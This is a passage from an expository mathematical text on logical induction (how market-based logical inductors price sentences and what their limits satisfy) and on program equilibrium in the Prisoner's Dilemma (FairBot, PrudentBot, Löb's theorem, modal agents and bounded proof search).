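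A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 80 cents. The price of Aₙ on day n can be 85 cents or less on only finitely many days, because otherwise the trader would always find another share to buy after its last one paid out. The same argument applies to traders with thresholds of 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on, so the price must approach $1.

### How a program finds the prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues simulates a market that contains every efficient trader. It needs a list of these traders, but no program can determine in general whether another program is efficient. The algorithm therefore lists every pair of a program and a time limit, such as 5n³ steps on day n. If the program does not produce a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and nothing else. The kth trader on the list enters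 the market on day k.

The algorithm next makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any trade that could take a copy's losses beyond its budget in an open world, and stops a copy for good once its budget is gone in some open world. Theorems affect the prices only through this step, by closing worlds. The worlds that remain open determine how much each copy can trade.

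One combined trader then places the weighted sum of the copies' orders, with weight 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ for the copy of trader k with budget b. These weights limit the copies' combined losses to $2. If some efficient trader exploited the market, so would its copy with a large enough budget. The combined trader would then exploit the market too, because losses of at most $2 cannot cancel unlimited gains.

The last step is to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit. Given any prices for the finitely many sentences it might trade today, an adjustment raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous because the trading strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader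 buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so none of these trades can make a profit in any world.

The fixed-point prices may be irrational, so the program searches lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

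If the trader from the example were alone in the market, the fixed points for Aₙ would be all prices of 90 cents or more. On day 10 the permitted gain is less than a tenth of a cent, which would allow a price of 89.99 cents but not 89.

Now add an equally weighted trader with a budget of $1 that sells a share of Aₙ at 60 cents or more and none at 50 cents or less. When both traders are active, their orders cancel at any price from 60 to 85 cents. Suppose the program picks 80 cents. The seller then loses 20 cents on each share in worlds where all these sentences are true. Because the sentences are theorems, deduction never rules out all of those worlds, so the seller's budget is gone after five sales. The next time the first trader has money to spend, the price has to be about 90 cents or more.

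*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows that the prices of any logical inductor, however it computes them, match those of some market that contains all the efficient traders. The proof constructs this market from the prices by adding one more trader, which always takes the opposite side of the others' combined order. Because no efficient trader can exploit the prices, the added trader's losses are bounded, so a finite budget covers them.

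### What the prices converge to

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many theorems from the criterion alone, so they hold for every logical inductor. The following theorems concern the limit, with PA as the theory.

The first is convergence, meaning that for every sentence A, the price Pₙ(A) approaches a limit, P∞(A). If it did not, the price would fall below some p − ε and rise above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 2ε each time without holding more than one share.

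The limit P∞ is coherent. It assigns 1 to every theorem of PA, and P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B) whenever PA proves that A and B are not both true. If P∞(A or B) were smaller than the sum by ε, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and the incompatibility had been published, then buy one share of "A or B" and sell one share each of A and B every day. The values of these shares cancel in every open world, so the trader would gain about ε a day.

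In the limit, P∞(A) is also 1 only if PA proves A, and 0 only if PA refutes A. Suppose the price of a sentence that PA does not refute went to 0. A trader could spend up to 50 cents on a first share when the price fell below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on a second when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total and collect an unlimited number of shares. On every day some open world makes the sentence true, so the trader's net worth would have no upper limit.

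A logical inductor's limiting credence in the consistency of PA therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The limiting credence function violates the Gaifman condition, as every limit-computable coherent function must.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

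The theorem behind the 90-cent example is called provability induction. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1. If PA refutes every sentence in the sequence, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 0. Both results hold however long the proofs are. By a companion theorem, the prices stay near 1 for a sequence of theorems, because the lowest price of Aₙ from day n onwards also approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

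Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences they cannot yet decide. For the program q, the sum of the credences on day n in "q prints 0 on input n", "q prints 1 on input n" and "q prints 2 on input n" approaches 1, even if no efficient algorithm can determine which of the three is true.

The theorem for unpredictable sentences concerns an efficiently computable sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … of sentences, each of which PA proves or refutes. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient rule can pick out a part of it with a different proportion of truths. More precisely, a rule gives each day a weight from 0 to 1 that depends continuously on the prices so far, and the weights have an infinite sum. The weighted proportion of true sentences must approach p for every such efficient rule. If the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches p. If the price were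 below p − ε infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days and gain about ε per share on average.

For example, let Aₙ be the statement that a certain digit of π is a 7. The digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could compute the digit by day n. If these digits are pseudorandom in the sense just defined, which nobody has proved, the price of Aₙ on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. That price is provisional, because the price of each Aₙ eventually goes to 0 or 1 when the deductive process settles Aₙ.

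Pettigrew's Personal Probabilism could not explain why 0.1 is a better credence than 0.99 for such a digit. Logical induction can, because a reasoner who kept assigning 0.99 would lose unlimited money to a simple trader. But this only explains what is wrong with a habit of assigning 0.99, not with a single credence about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

A related theorem concerns calibration. Among the days on which the price of Aₙ is close to 0.8, the proportion of true sentences approaches 0.8 if it converges at all. It may not converge when sentences come in batches. Suppose the first sentence, the next 10, the next 100 and so on each form a batch whose shared truth value depends on one remote digit of π. A credence of 0.5 is reasonable for every sentence. But after a batch of a billion true sentences, most of the sentences given 0.5 will have been true, and if the next batch is false, most will have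 been false.

### Credences about its own credences

A program computes the prices, so the language of arithmetic can express claims about them, including the sentence "dₙ prints 1", which is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n prices of such sentences approach 50 cents. If the price were noticeably lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were noticeably higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient continuous strategy can profit from the difference. Later, once there has been time to run dₙ, the price moves to $0 or $1.

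The construction that ruled out computable coherent credences is therefore harmless here. It forces an error of at least 1/2 on day n, because dₙ prints whichever output the price does not favour, but a price near 50 cents keeps the error close to that minimum.

The last theorem concerns trust in later beliefs. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes today that its credence in Aₙ will be above p on some later day, its credence in Aₙ on that supposition is at least p. To state this exactly, let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can compute in a time polynomial in f(n). Let w be 0 if the price of Aₙ on day f(n) is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δₙ, and in proportion between the two, where the margins δₙ are positive and efficiently computable. Write Eₙ for the expected value according to the prices on day n, and let [Aₙ] be 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

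Eₙ([Aₙ] × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w),

up to an error that approaches 0 as n grows.

The theorem uses a gradual weight w because it would fail with an abrupt threshold for sentences like "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, this sentence is false, so a reasoner who supposes that the price will be that high should give the sentence a credence near 0 rather than 1/2. In a simpler companion result with no threshold, the difference between today's credence in Aₙ and today's expectation of the credence on day f(n) approaches 0. In the long run, a logical inductor therefore does not expect its credences to move in a predictable direction.

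### Why no program can bound the rate of convergence

A program that always halts and returns exact fractions computes each day's prices. So, by the argument from the program d, on every day some theorem of PA has a price of 1/2 or less, or some sentence that PA refutes has a price above 1/2. The algorithm above gives only finitely many sentences a price above 0 on any day, so its prices are incoherent, with infinitely many theorems priced at 0.

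The limit is coherent and assigns probability 1 only to theorems. Computing it therefore requires a halting oracle, which is also sufficient, and no program can bound how fast the prices approach the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute a bound on how long prices take to approach 1, even if the bound only has to hold for theorems. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence A and every ε, a day g(A, ε) after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is a theorem. One could then decide whether PA proves A by running two searches at once, one for a proof of A and one for an ε and a day after g(A, ε) on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. The second search succeeds exactly when A is not a theorem, because the limiting price is then below 1. But no program can decide what PA proves, so no program can compute g.

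Provability induction has the same restriction. For every efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the prices stay close to 1 after some day, but no program can find such a day in general, because a sequence may consist of a single theorem repeated forever.

### Finite stretches, running time and classical logic

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor however one changes its prices on finitely many days. The logical induction criterion would therefore permit a credence of 0.99 in "q prints 7" for the thousand years that program q, from an earlier example, takes to run. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limits, that a guess gives no sign of how good it is, applies here too.

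The criterion is still much stronger than coherence in the limit. A reasoner that is only coherent in the limit may misjudge every Aₙ in a sequence of theorems until the proof of Aₙ arrives, and so make infinitely many bad forecasts. A logical inductor's forecast of Aₙ on day n is wrong by more than a given amount for only finitely many n.

The specific algorithm also guarantees more than the criterion does. Its combined trader gains less than $1, and the copies together lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If the trader from the example is number 20 on the list and has a budget of $1, its gains stay below about $6.3 million. Each purchase at 80 cents gains it 20 cents, so it can make at most about 31 million of them. This is a definite, finite bound on the number of mistakes, but it is a poor one, and it doesn't limit the number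 of days over which they occur.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It tries one list of prices after another, and for each list it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's trades, a number that doubles with every added sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. That theory is an uncomputable ideal, but its basic method of weighting many predictors by their success is common in practical statistics. The algorithm also doesn't choose which sentences are worth thinking about, which was half of Savage's problem.

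Some of the slowness is unavoidable. If a program could compute a logical inductor's prices for day n in time polynomial in n, a trader would have time to compute the price of "dₙ prints 1" and, from that, what dₙ prints. It could then exploit the market by placing a fixed order on the winning side and gaining at least 50 cents each time. A logical inductor therefore always needs more time than the traders it must not be exploited by. Restricting the traders to, say, n² steps gives a faster inductor that learns fewer patterns.

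Another objection is that the framework assumes classical logic instead of deriving it. Every world, open or closed, makes exactly one of A and "not A" true, so a trader can profit whenever the two prices don't add up to $1. The prices come to obey the laws of probability because the rule for valuing shares already contains classical logic. Dutch book arguments have the same weakness, since their conclusion depends on which worlds count as possible.

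Other rules for valuing shares lead to other laws of probability. Sam Eisenstat has worked out an unpublished version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" in general. In that version, the prices of A and "not A" need not add up to $1, although their prices conditional on "A or not A" do. Assuming classical logic does little harm if the aim is to predict what PA proves, because PA's proofs use classical logic too. But because the market assumes classical logic, its success is not evidence for classical logic or the classical laws of probability.

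### Betting on sentences that are never settled

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction depends on a chosen theory, so it cannot explain why anyone should trust PA. They also object that it ignores the meaning of "some" and "every". The second objection is overstated, since coherence makes the limiting credence in "some number has the property" at least as high as the credence in each instance. But coherence does not guarantee the Gaifman condition.

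Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want bets that depend on whether a sentence is true rather than on whether a theory proves it. Paying on day t according to whether the sentence holds among the numbers up to t doesn't work, because "some number is at least as large as every number" is false but holds among the numbers up to t for every t. They prove that no computable payment rule of this kind converges to the truth value of every sentence.

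They turn each bet into a game instead. The holder of a share in "some number has φ" may name a finite set of numbers and exchange the share for one in "some number in this set has φ". If the share is in "every number has φ", an opponent names the set, and the holder must accept a share in "every number in this set has φ" in exchange. The moves continue until the share is in a bounded sentence, and it then pays $1 if that sentence is true.

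For example, the holder of a share in "for every number there is a larger number that begins a pair of twin primes" plays against an opponent who names a number. If the opponent names 1,000, the holder can search upwards and name 1,019. Both 1,019 and 1,021 are prime, so the share pays $1. The holder can always win by searching this way if there are infinitely many twin primes. Otherwise, the opponent can always win by naming a number beyond the last pair.

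Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that the prices in such a market converge, and that the price of a sentence approaches $1 if its holder has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent. They accept that some true sentences have no such strategy. An example is "for every program there is a step by which it has halted, if it ever halts". PA proves this easily, so a logical inductor's price for it approaches $1. But to win the game, the holder would have to name a large enough step for any program the opponent chose, which would solve the halting problem.

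Their theorem about winning strategies cannot be right as stated if a program computes the prices. The sentence about twin primes is a Π₂ sentence. If a Π₂ sentence is true, its holder can win by searching, and if it is false, the opponent can win by naming a counterexample. The prices would therefore converge to the truth value of every Π₂ sentence, and a program with a halting oracle could decide them all, which is impossible. The gap in the proof seems to be that the rules let a player postpone a move forever, so a holder with a winning strategy may never be paid. A deadline for moves would prevent this, but a holder whose search took longer than the deadline would then lose on a true sentence.

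## Cooperation between idealised agents with unlimited proof search

Two programs that read each other's code can both cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example if each cooperates when it can prove that the other will. If the proof search is unlimited, no computer can run such an agent against every opponent, but a computer can often work out how two of these agents would play each other.

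### Choosing programs instead of actions

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program. Each program can read the others' text, and its output determines its player's move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player could do better by changing only their own program. The programs must halt, which Tennenholtz guarantees by using a programming language without loops.

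Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If one program defects regardless of the other program, the other player can do no better than defect too. But suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, although it is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

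Tennenholtz proves that the same method supports any outcome of the original game, including outcomes of randomised play, that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1. For example, matching programs could have the row player always cooperate and the column player cooperate with probability 0.6. The row player then averages 1.2 and the column player 2.4. Neither gains by switching programs, because the other player's program would detect the mismatch and defect, leaving the player who switched with at most 1.

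The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit it to 1988 work by J. V. Howard. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, also find the copy-recognising program in 1984 work by Preston McAfee. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot.

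CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But if two people write CliqueBot independently and one adds a comment or an extra space, the two versions defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with.

Simulation, in which a program runs its opponent's code and then makes the same move, looks more flexible. It works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But when two simulators meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how to avoid this by giving each program a small probability of acting without simulating.

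### Proofs in place of credences

An agent could instead reason about its opponent's code without running it. If the opponent always halts, a coherent credence about its move has to be 1 or 0, so an agent that acts on the credence makes the same move as one that acts on a proof of the opponent's move. If the opponent might search for ever, PA may not decide its move, and coherence then allows any credence, whereas there is always a definite answer to whether PA has a proof.

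Barasz and colleagues chose provability for another reason. Its logic offered a formal way to handle questions like "what would they do if I did this". Their simplest agent that reasons about its opponent is FairBot, which cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot", and defects otherwise. The definition can mention FairBot itself by the same method that lets a program refer to its own code.

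FairBot is unexploitable, because PA's theorems are true and FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. Its move against another FairBot is less obvious, because each cooperates if PA proves that the other does, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem to fit this rule.

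### Löb's theorem and two FairBots

The notation □A stands for the sentence of arithmetic "some number codes a proof of A in PA". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if PA proves "if □A, then A", then PA proves A.

PA proves "if □A, then A" only when it proves A, which is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes the implication for every sentence A. If A is "0 = 1", for instance, the implication amounts to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

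The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to every consistent extension of PA with listable axioms. Suppose PA proves "if □A, then A", and consider the theory that adds "not A" to PA as an axiom. This theory proves "not □A", meaning that PA has no proof of A. It also proves that if PA has no proof of A, then adding "not A" to PA cannot lead to a contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not A" to PA leads to a contradiction, PA proves A.

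Now take two FairBots in different programming languages, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues, who credit Vladimir Slepnev with the result, prove as follows that both cooperate:

1. PA proves "if □A, then B", because FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves that FairBot₁ does. In the same way, PA proves "if □B, then A".
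2. PA therefore proves "if □A and □B, then A and B".
3. PA also proves "if □(A and B), then □A and □B", because a proof of "A and B" leads directly to a proof of each part.
4. Together, these give "if □(A and B), then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

So each FairBot has the proof it needs, and both cooperate. The argument depends only on what the two agents do, so it still holds if they are written differently.

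A similar argument for mutual defection fails at the first step, which requires PA to prove "if PA proves that FairBot₁ defects, then FairBot₂ defects". FairBot₂ defects only if PA has no proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. PA must be consistent for a proof that FairBot₁ defects to rule out a proof that it cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. LaVictoire, in a blog post also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives this as the reason for the asymmetry between the two outcomes.

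The FairBots need not use the same theory. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA plus "PA is consistent" cooperates with one using PA plus "PA is inconsistent", because the argument can run entirely inside PA and both theories prove everything PA proves. But the FairBot with the false axiom is exploitable. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 will always defect, yet this FairBot cooperates with it because the FairBot's theory proves that the opponent cooperates.

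### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is a defect, because anything that doesn't respond to predictions of an agent's behaviour can play the part of CooperateBot. They give the facetious example of someone with a cold who could "repay" the virus for staying mild by going out and spreading it, which few people would feel obliged to do.

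An agent can avoid this only by considering how its opponent treats third parties. Suppose an agent looks only at what PA proves about the opponent's move against it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. The agent has the same information about both opponents, so it must cooperate with both.

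PrudentBot therefore also checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". PrudentBot cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The condition about DefectBot must use the stronger theory because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA disproves this, so PA could prove it only if PA were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA+1 proves but PA cannot. The same is true of "PrudentBot defects against DefectBot". If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

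With PA+1, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. PA can verify that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. So PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and the argument for two FairBots applies, as it does for two PrudentBots. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot but does not defect against DefectBot.

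The table gives the row agent's payoff first. Payoffs of 2, 2 mean that both cooperate, and 1, 1 that both defect.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any pairing of FairBots and PrudentBots is a program equilibrium, because a player can get more than 2 against either agent only by exploiting it, which is impossible. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that FairBot against PrudentBot is also a strong Nash equilibrium. Even if both players switched programs together, they could not make one better off without making the other worse off.

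### What no program can do

FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's moves against the agent itself or against certain simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot in PrudentBot's case. PrudentBot's use of PA+1 fits this definition because PA+1 proves A exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then A". CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself, and Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent makes the same move against any two opponents that PA proves to behave identically.

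No program can compute FairBot's move against every opponent. For any program p, let Xₚ be an opponent that runs p and cooperates once p halts. If p halts, PA proves that Xₚ cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. If p runs forever, PA has no such proof, so FairBot defects. A program that always computed FairBot's move would therefore solve the halting problem.

A program that searched for the proof would cooperate whenever FairBot does, but it would run for ever whenever FairBot defects, even against DefectBot. It could also search for a proof that the opponent does not cooperate, and defect if it found one. It would then reach a decision against every opponent that always halts, but it would still search for ever against Xₚ if p never halts and PA cannot prove this.

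A halting oracle removes the difficulty because deciding what PA proves is exactly as hard as deciding which programs halt, as *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains. FairBot therefore needs a halting oracle and nothing stronger, as do coherent credences that give probability 1 only to theorems. A halting oracle is also enough for every other modal agent, since each agent's move depends on the answers to finitely many questions about what PA proves.

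### Computing a match between modal agents

If both players are modal agents and we know the formulas that define them, an ordinary program can compute the outcome. The program uses provability logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and □, but no numbers or claims about all numbers. According to *A primer on provability logic*, this logic proves exactly the general laws of provability that PA proves, and a program can decide whether it proves a given formula.

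In a match, each agent's definition refers to the other's move, so the two definitions form a pair of equations. For example, if A is the statement that FairBot cooperates with its own copy, the equation is "A if and only if □A". Because every reference to a move is within the scope of a □, such equations have only one solution, up to provable equivalence. Here, the solution is that A is true.

Barasz and colleagues find the solution with Kripke semantics, a method that evaluates a formula in a series of imagined situations. Here we can number these situations as stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and use two rules:

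- "PA proves A" holds at a stage if A holds at every earlier stage.
- "PA+1 proves A" holds at a stage if A holds at every earlier stage other than stage 0.

At stage 0 there are no earlier stages, so PA "proves" everything, as an inconsistent theory does. At stage 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At stage 2, PA+1 is consistent, but adding an axiom that PA+1 is consistent would produce an inconsistent theory, and so on. All these theories are in fact consistent, so the actual outcome is the one the stages settle on.

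The table shows PrudentBot's match against FairBot, with C for cooperation and D for defection. It also includes "WeakBot", a version of PrudentBot that uses PA for both conditions.

| Move | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
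| WeakBot against FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against WeakBot | C | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, where PA proves everything, and defects from stage 1 onwards. PrudentBot ignores stage 0 when it checks how FairBot plays against DefectBot, so FairBot always passes. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate if the other has cooperated at every earlier stage, so both cooperate at every stage. WeakBot takes stage 0 into account, so FairBot fails the check from stage 1 onwards and WeakBot defects. At stage 2, FairBot defects too, because WeakBot defected at stage 1.

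The calculation always ends. Each claim of the form "PA proves A" starts out true and can change only once, to false. If none of these claims changes from one stage to the next, the agents' moves stay the same too, and nothing can change after that. A match with k such claims therefore settles by stage k.

Two of the authors wrote a program that computes these matches, which *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes as efficient enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Berns has formalised modal agents in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer.

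This is consistent with the uncomputability of FairBot, because provability logic cannot describe opponents like Xₚ, which can run any program. The method also needs the agents' formulas, and no program can in general tell from an opponent's code whether it is a modal agent, or which formula describes it. A computer could therefore work out the results of a tournament if the players submit formulas, but not if they submit arbitrary code.

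### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four agents in the payoff table, but no agent can be best against every opponent, because for any agent X there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a more useful standard among modal agents and found three obstacles.

TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against it, while PrudentBot gets only 1 because it defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents make different moves against the same modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent does at least as well as all the others against every modal opponent.

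JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. The most profitable policy is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against JustBot, which would still cooperate. A program can do this by recognising FairBot's exact code, but a modal agent has to treat FairBot and JustBot alike because they make the same move against every opponent.

The third obstacle is a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each whole number K. Let PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on up to PA+K. The WaitFairBot for K cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot. It would cooperate with CooperateBot, but any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough.

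When the agents' actions are calculated in stages, WaitFairBot defects at every stage up to K, exactly as DefectBot does. If the other agent settles on defection against DefectBot before stage K, it is also defecting against WaitFairBot at stage K. WaitFairBot then has no proof of cooperation at any later stage, so both agents keep defecting. An agent could avoid this for one value of K by considering stronger theories, but every modal agent considers only finitely many, so some larger K still leads to mutual defection.

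Barasz and colleagues leave open the possibility of a useful standard of optimality. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, because agents like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. This is plausible, but provability logic cannot express judgments about which opponents are likely. A later commenter on Arbital's *Modal combat* doubts that modal agents have any deeply useful form of optimality, and prefers to study decisions with logical inductors because provability logic is more restrictive.

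### From proofs to real agents

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, which LaVictoire and colleagues say would be unusual even among artificial agents. The agents also have unlimited time to search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues state that versions with a large enough limit on proof length would behave the same way, but concede that even these might need intractably long computations.

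Barasz and colleagues are cautious about applying the results to people, whose ability to read one another is only slightly like reading source code. Governments and companies may be closer to the model, but Barasz and colleagues do not think it applies straightforwardly to them either. They claim only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

One of their open questions is what would happen if agents reasoned with probabilities instead of proofs. They expect this to allow randomised strategies and bring in the complications of bargaining, in which players must settle on one of several acceptable outcomes. Such agents would be useful, according to Levine, because FairBot treats an opponent that almost certainly cooperates, but has not been proved to, the same way as DefectBot. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before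 any proof is available, and Levine suggests that logical induction could supply it. However, the logical induction criterion allows any credence on a particular day, so it does not guarantee a good prediction in a single match.

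## Cooperation between agents with limited proof search

No program can compute FairBot's move against every opponent, because no program can determine in general that a proof does not exist. But a program can check every string of at most k characters, cooperate if one of them is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and defect otherwise. This limited FairBot, also called DupocBot(k) for "defect unless proof of cooperation", always halts. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, but nobody has worked out how large k has to be.

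Against simple opponents, the proof-length limit k only has to be large enough for a simple proof. DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot when k = 10, because ten characters are too few to write the proof, but it cooperates when k = 10⁹. It defects against DefectBot at every k, since no proof of a false sentence exists.

### Why both searches seem bound to run out

When two DupocBots meet, each must find a short proof that the other cooperates. The obvious proof would trace the other's run, but for DupocBot(k) that trace would be far longer than k characters, because the program checks every string of up to k characters. A proof that one agent cooperates also seems to need a proof that the other does, and so on without end. Both searches would then fail, and both agents would defect.

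Almost everyone reasons this way at first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, reports that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and faculty made the same mistake after five minutes of discussion.

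A proof can use the general fact that the search finds a short proof whenever one exists, so it does not have to follow the searches step by step. A single argument covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k lengthens the proof by little more than the digits of k. For k = 10¹², that is 40 binary digits.

### The bounded Löb theorem

Critch makes this precise with a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof lengths. Let □[n]A stand for the sentence "A has a proof of at most n characters". The proof system can be PA with binary notation and abbreviations. Binary notation matters because PA's own name for k, a string of k S's followed by 0, is longer than k characters.

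The theorem concerns a computable function f and a formula p(k) about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, "if □[f(k)]p(k), then p(k)". If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

How fast f must grow depends on the length of a proof that another proof exists. If A has a proof of n characters, the system can prove □[n]A by describing that proof and checking it. Let E(n) be a bound on the length of this second proof. Then f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

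The proof uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). It has six steps:

1. The usual method of self-reference gives a formula ψ(k) that the system proves equivalent to "if □[g(k)]ψ(k), then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Adding about log k characters turns this into a proof of "if □[g(k)]ψ(k), then p(k)".
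3. On the same supposition, □[g(k)]ψ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) characters.
4. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k). For large k, its total length is below f(k), so □[f(k)]p(k) holds. The assumption of the theorem then gives p(k).
5. The system can carry out steps 2 to 4 itself. It therefore proves, for all large k, "if □[g(k)]ψ(k), then p(k)", which is equivalent to ψ(k).
6. Step 5 produces one proof of fixed length that covers all large k. Putting in a particular k adds about log k characters, so ψ(k) has a proof shorter than g(k) once k is large enough. The system can verify this too, so it proves □[g(k)]ψ(k) and, by step 5, p(k).

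Steps 4 and 6 hold only for large k, which is why there is a threshold. They also require the system itself to prove that f eventually exceeds the lengths in question. This should be routine for a simple function such as f(k) = k, but a system cannot prove every true claim about growth rates.

### FairBot against itself, and fair agents

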